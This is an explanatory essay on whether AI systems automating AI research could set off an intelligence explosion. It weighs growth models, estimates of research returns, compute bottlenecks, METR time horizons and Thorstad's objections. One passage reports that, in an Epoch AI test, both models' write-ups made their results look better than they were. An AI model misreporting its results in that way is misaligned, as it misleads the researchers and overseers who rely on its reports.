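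A good score on a computer test is therefore a poor substitute for a laboratory result. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 43.7 percent of the proteins designed by OpenAI's newest internal model met a benchmark's requirements, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, a specialized program. But the benchmark runs on a computer, and nobody has yet made and tested the newest model's designs. In the laboratory, GPT-6.2 had a lower success rate than the 19 percent in the original RFdiffusion paper, which used a partly different set of targets. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value.

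Onava's tests also don't show whether the 35 proteins bind to anything in the body besides their targets, how long they last, or whether they do anything useful once bound. OpenAI next plans to test whether molecules like these have the biological effects it wants, such as killing cancer cells.

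## When AI systems do the research on AI

OpenAI needed a laboratory to test its proteins, but AI developers can test a new training method on a computer. AI systems might therefore be able to design and test improvements to AI without much human help. Each improvement would give developers more or better AI systems to look for the next one.

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing, described this loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

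AI systems that design their own successors might not set off an intelligence explosion, because that requires the gains to stay large or grow. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much intelligence an AI would get back if it used its intelligence to improve AI. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. In Chicago the average reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, the average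 may be about 2.3.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. Progress fizzles if each further gain takes exponentially more computing. It resembles ordinary economic growth if AI systems get about the same returns from reinvesting their gains as people have for decades. It explodes if the returns are much higher, and he argues for this outcome. One reason he gives is that scientists have never been able to use a discovery to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. Another is that human ancestors became much more intelligent without exponentially more time to evolve. The evolutionary argument is weak evidence about engineering, since evolution and engineering find improvements in very different ways.

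### When better software supplies more researchers

The premise, when applied to human researchers, concerns how much a larger stock of knowledge helps the same number of people. When AI systems do the research, new knowledge also increases the number of researchers. Kremer's account of population growth has a similar loop, in which better farming fed more people, who then had more ideas. But raising and educating a child takes decades, while a developer with a spare computer can start another copy of a program in minutes.

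Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in the percentage form of the growth equation, and leaving out a constant, gives

growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Suppose AI systems take over all AI research at a time when software efficiency is growing fast enough to double in a year. With λ at 1, the next three doublings look like this:

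| β | Growth rate after each doubling | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Up 74 percent | 9 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 1 | Unchanged | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | Down to a quarter | 2.2 years | 8.7 years | 35 years |

In the top row, the formula reaches infinity after about 22 months. The β of 0.2 is the estimate for computer chips, and the β of 3 is the rounded estimate for the US economy. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the formula predicts an explosion with the chip estimate and a severe slowdown with the economy-wide one.

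Automation also lets growth accelerate under a weaker form of the premise. With a constant number of human researchers, growth can accelerate only if φ is above 1. If AI researchers multiply with the software, the condition is φ > 1 − λ, since φ is 1 − β. When λ is 1, any φ above 0 is enough, which is the middle reading. When λ is 0.5, φ has to be above 0.5.

The estimate for chips doesn't directly apply to AI, because it measures progress in transistors. If doubling the transistor count let computers do twice as much research, the extra research would easily make up for the added difficulty of the next doubling. An increase of only 5 percent wouldn't be enough, and progress would slow down. A forecast therefore needs estimates for AI software.

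### Estimates for AI software

Most studies estimate the ratio λ/β, often called the returns to research. Growth accelerates if this ratio is above 1. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), an early attempt, shows how much the method can matter. The best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. From 2013 to 2024, each improvement let it play equally well with less computing, and its developers recorded how many tests they ran each day. Dividing the growth rate of the program's efficiency by that of the number of tests gives a ratio of 2.4, which would mean an explosion. But neither series grew steadily, and the program improved abruptly in 2020 when developers added a neural network. A statistical model that allows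 for such jumps gives a ratio of 0.83, which would mean a slowdown.

For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject, and used the data to narrow a very wide initial range of possible ratios.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | λ/β | 90 percent range |
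|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (for planning problems) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above it, and SAT solvers aren't AI researchers.

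Erdil and colleagues also reanalyzed Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy and got a ratio of about 0.25. But research effort and productivity rose together so closely that the 66 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations would be for estimating λ and β separately. The data can't even rule out that extra researchers had no effect, so the β of 3 is a poor guide to AI.

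Two studies from Forethought, a research organization, put the ratio for AI software slightly or well above 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew, and got a range of 1 to 4. They concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. Their model holds computing power constant and lets research labor grow with the software, as in the derivation above, but it also caps how efficient software can become.

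A ratio slightly above 1 doesn't imply sudden change. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, and growth speeds up by only 7 percent with each doubling. Software improving fast enough to double in a year would take about seven years to improve a thousandfold, compared with ten if growth never sped up.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio for language models in two ways. The first used published papers as the measure of effort and gave 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The second used data from OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. Weighted by their shares of research spending, these figures imply that effort slightly more than tripled each year. Software efficiency roughly tripled, so the ratio is about 0.96.

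Both measures miss ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision research. Effort outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly than effort inside them, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise the ratio. Nobody knows by how much, but a modest correction could move the ratio from 0.96 to above 1.

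### More copies or better researchers

The calculation so far treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible and divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much output AI produces per unit of computing on research tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

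Progress can keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff only if efficiency and capability both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their own tasks faster and faster, but progress is limited by how quickly people do the rest. Improving capability alone lets AI systems take over more tasks, but developers have to spread the same computing power over all of them.

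Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by how fast the computing needed to reach a given score on a science test has fallen, combined with estimates of how much more efficient training has become. Efficiency has grown 1.07 times as fast as the leading companies' staff, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. At that ratio, each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep growth from slowing.

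No public data show what share of AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates it from time horizons, a measure from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 percent success rate, where length is how long a skilled person needs. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still requires people. The resulting ratio for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

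In 200,000 simulations covering the uncertainty in these estimates, both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, but in none of those in the slowest fifth. Measuring the rate of efficiency progress more accurately would remove more of the uncertainty than better measurements of everything else combined.

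The high ratio for capability depends on the assumptions that longer tasks are harder for AI and that a model can do every task below its horizon. A researcher may need only a minute to decide which experiment to run next, but a model that can complete day-long coding tasks might still choose badly. If AI research contains many short tasks that models do badly, the time horizon overstates how much of the work AI can take over.

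### The limit set by computing power

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. If a company suddenly has a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them may have to wait to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how this limit on computing changes the condition. The answer depends on how easily researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder, for instance by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. The middle row of the table assumes that computing accounts for two thirds of research spending.

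| Can thinking replace experiments? | Condition for an explosion | φ required if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | λ > β | Above 0 |
| Partly, at a steadily rising cost | λ/3 > β | Above 2/3 |
| Only up to a limit | β < 0 | Above 1 |

In the bottom row, the available computing power caps effective research effort, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers. Progress then accelerates only if φ is above 1, which is more than the strong reading requires. If φ were above 1, progress would already accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, so Whitfill and Wu consider such a value fairly implausible.

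They tried to find out which row is right by looking at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. For every 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 28 percent more computing per employee. This puts AI research in the top row.

But the models also grew, and the cost of running an experiment at close to the size of the best current model rose faster than wages. If researchers have to test ideas at that scale, their progress depends on how many such experiments their company can run. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to about zero, meaning that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all.

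The data are too weak to decide between the two. The study has only 27 observations and assumes that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which especially weakens the second estimate. The true proportion may also be very different. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

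Ho and Whitfill show that if computing is two thirds of the total, as in the middle row, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise effective effort by only 26 percent. Every estimate of λ/β would then fall by a factor of three. The central estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the other central estimates would also be below 1.

One reply is that companies have already changed the amount of computing per researcher enormously, and progress hasn't stopped for lack of computing or researchers. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, one of them should have become a hard limit by now. This is a good argument against treating total computing as the bottleneck, but it's weaker if the bottleneck is the number of large experiments, which has changed much less.

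AI research may also make a great deal of progress before it reaches a limit. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which labor can only partly replace computing. Under that formula, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would improve software at most about 30 times as fast as today. That rules out infinite growth, but at the maximum speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

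Better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if researchers use the freed computing to build larger models and then need larger experiments. Some improvements also have their full effect only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods have improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If the amount of computing stopped growing, such improvements would eventually stop making models better.

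Outside these models, the world's total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. More capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which is another feedback loop. This loop is slower than copying software because companies have to build factories, data centers and power plants.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical work on the existing data won't settle the question. They propose experiments, such as randomly giving researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and measuring how much progress they make. This would directly test whether computing power limits progress, but an experiment on the largest models would cost as much as training one of them.

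### What AI researchers have achieved

METR reported in November that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Its earlier estimates were 6.4 months for 2019 to 2025 and 4.3 months for the period since 2023. In March 2025, the best public models could complete tasks of about an hour. They can now manage up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

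A strong feedback loop would produce a falling doubling time. But companies also hired more researchers and bought more computing, just as the number of scientists grew along with the papers Price counted. Tadepalli uses an estimate in which better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and more computing accounts for the rest. METR's new doubling time would raise his ratio for capability from 3.45 to about 4.1, but it would barely change how often his simulations produce an explosion, because efficiency is usually the limiting factor.

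Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it works now, with people still doing much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, research effort must also roughly double over those 4.5 points, or rise by about 15 percent per point.

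They estimate that the actual productivity gain is no more than about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

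The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and writing code is only part of research. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the loop could be below the threshold on average and still cross it soon.

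AI systems have also improved AI directly. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a way to cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with its researchers' decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This is encouraging evidence about research judgment, though it comes from the company that makes the models.

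Inventing a new method is a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to improve on existing ways of training AI, then compared their results with a method that humans had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

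In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers judged the resulting papers and rejected both.

The failures fit a pattern, although one invention and two papers are a small sample and models are improving quickly. AI systems do very well when they can check whether an answer is right, as in the mathematics of 2026, and worse when they have to decide what is worth trying or whether the evidence supports a claim. In Tadepalli's terms, those decisions are still among the tasks that need people. They also matter more as everything else gets faster, because a lab that can run a hundred times as many experiments still has to choose which ones to run.

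Automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose half the computing needed to train a model goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for the first process, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts growth spurts and think they are very likely, since AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

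### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself for long enough to leave people far behind. He argues against a much stronger claim than λ > β. As he defines it, AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, through growth that stays exponential or faster throughout. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This is a fair standard for that claim, but an AI industry that accelerated for three or four doublings and then slowed could still change the world a great deal.

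His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He points to the rising research effort needed to sustain Moore's law. AI systems may be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but once the easy discoveries have been made, they too would be left with the harder ones.

That example also shows why an explosion is possible even when ideas get harder to find. While research effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If effort had grown even a thousandth as much as the transistor count, progress would have sped up. The condition λ > β already accounts for the rising difficulty, so an explosion depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

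Thorstad answers that more computing doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponentially more computing produced only linear gains in performance. If each doubling of computing adds the same small amount of intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing to grow faster than exponentially.

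This depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizons, published after his paper, are a reasonable candidate. But the inputs have grown exponentially too, so the horizons don't show that AI could keep improving this fast without more computing. The objection also applies less to efficiency than to intelligence. If a program needs half the computing, the same hardware can run twice as many copies of it, even if none of them is smarter.

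Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a computer program has ten equally slow parts and engineers speed up nine of them, the whole program can run at most ten times faster. Research may be more flexible, since people can move to the tasks that AI can't do, and progress on some tasks can partly make up for slow progress on others. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of how well tasks can substitute for one another, automating 90 percent of research tasks could multiply research effort by up to about 370, given unlimited computing. Without any such substitution, the limit is Thorstad's ten. Both limits rise if AI takes over more tasks, so bottlenecks stop the acceleration only if some important tasks remain unautomated for a long time.

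His remaining objection is physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and power, materials and new factories take time and money. These constraints mainly affect hardware, and a software explosion would run on existing chips. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a more intelligent designer will build a proportionally more intelligent system. As evidence, Chalmers pointed out that Turing wasn't enormously more capable than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from the ability to design machines, since some of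 Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to do what he did.

Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, modeled the speed of improvement as the effort applied to AI divided by how strongly the problem resists it. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements to a new kind of AI could come quickly, but he finds nothing in Bostrom's scenarios to show that resistance would stay low for so long. The estimates of λ/β have the same weakness, because they come from periods when people did the research. They all rely on the assumption that the ratio will stay roughly the same after AI takes over and software improves many times more.

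### Faster research and its effects on everything else

Even if AI research accelerated, other kinds of progress might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as writing more efficient code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own improvement. It could therefore get rapidly better at AI research, mathematics and programming while its progress remained slow in work that is harder to check. Or AI researchers might discover a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples, and the acceleration would spread to other work.

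In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations will determine how fast its effects arrive, because institutions take time to change how they work. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

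The results from Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues support their view of current models, though the gap could narrow if AI gets better at judging research. Even then, their point about institutions would hold. A hospital won't adopt a treatment faster because a program designed it in an hour instead of a year, and a trial that has to follow patients for five years will take just as long.

Institutions could slow the loop as well as affect its consequences. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would slow AI research if it needs more computing to keep accelerating, but would have much less effect if software alone is enough. Kapoor and colleagues favor reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense against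 the risks of AI.
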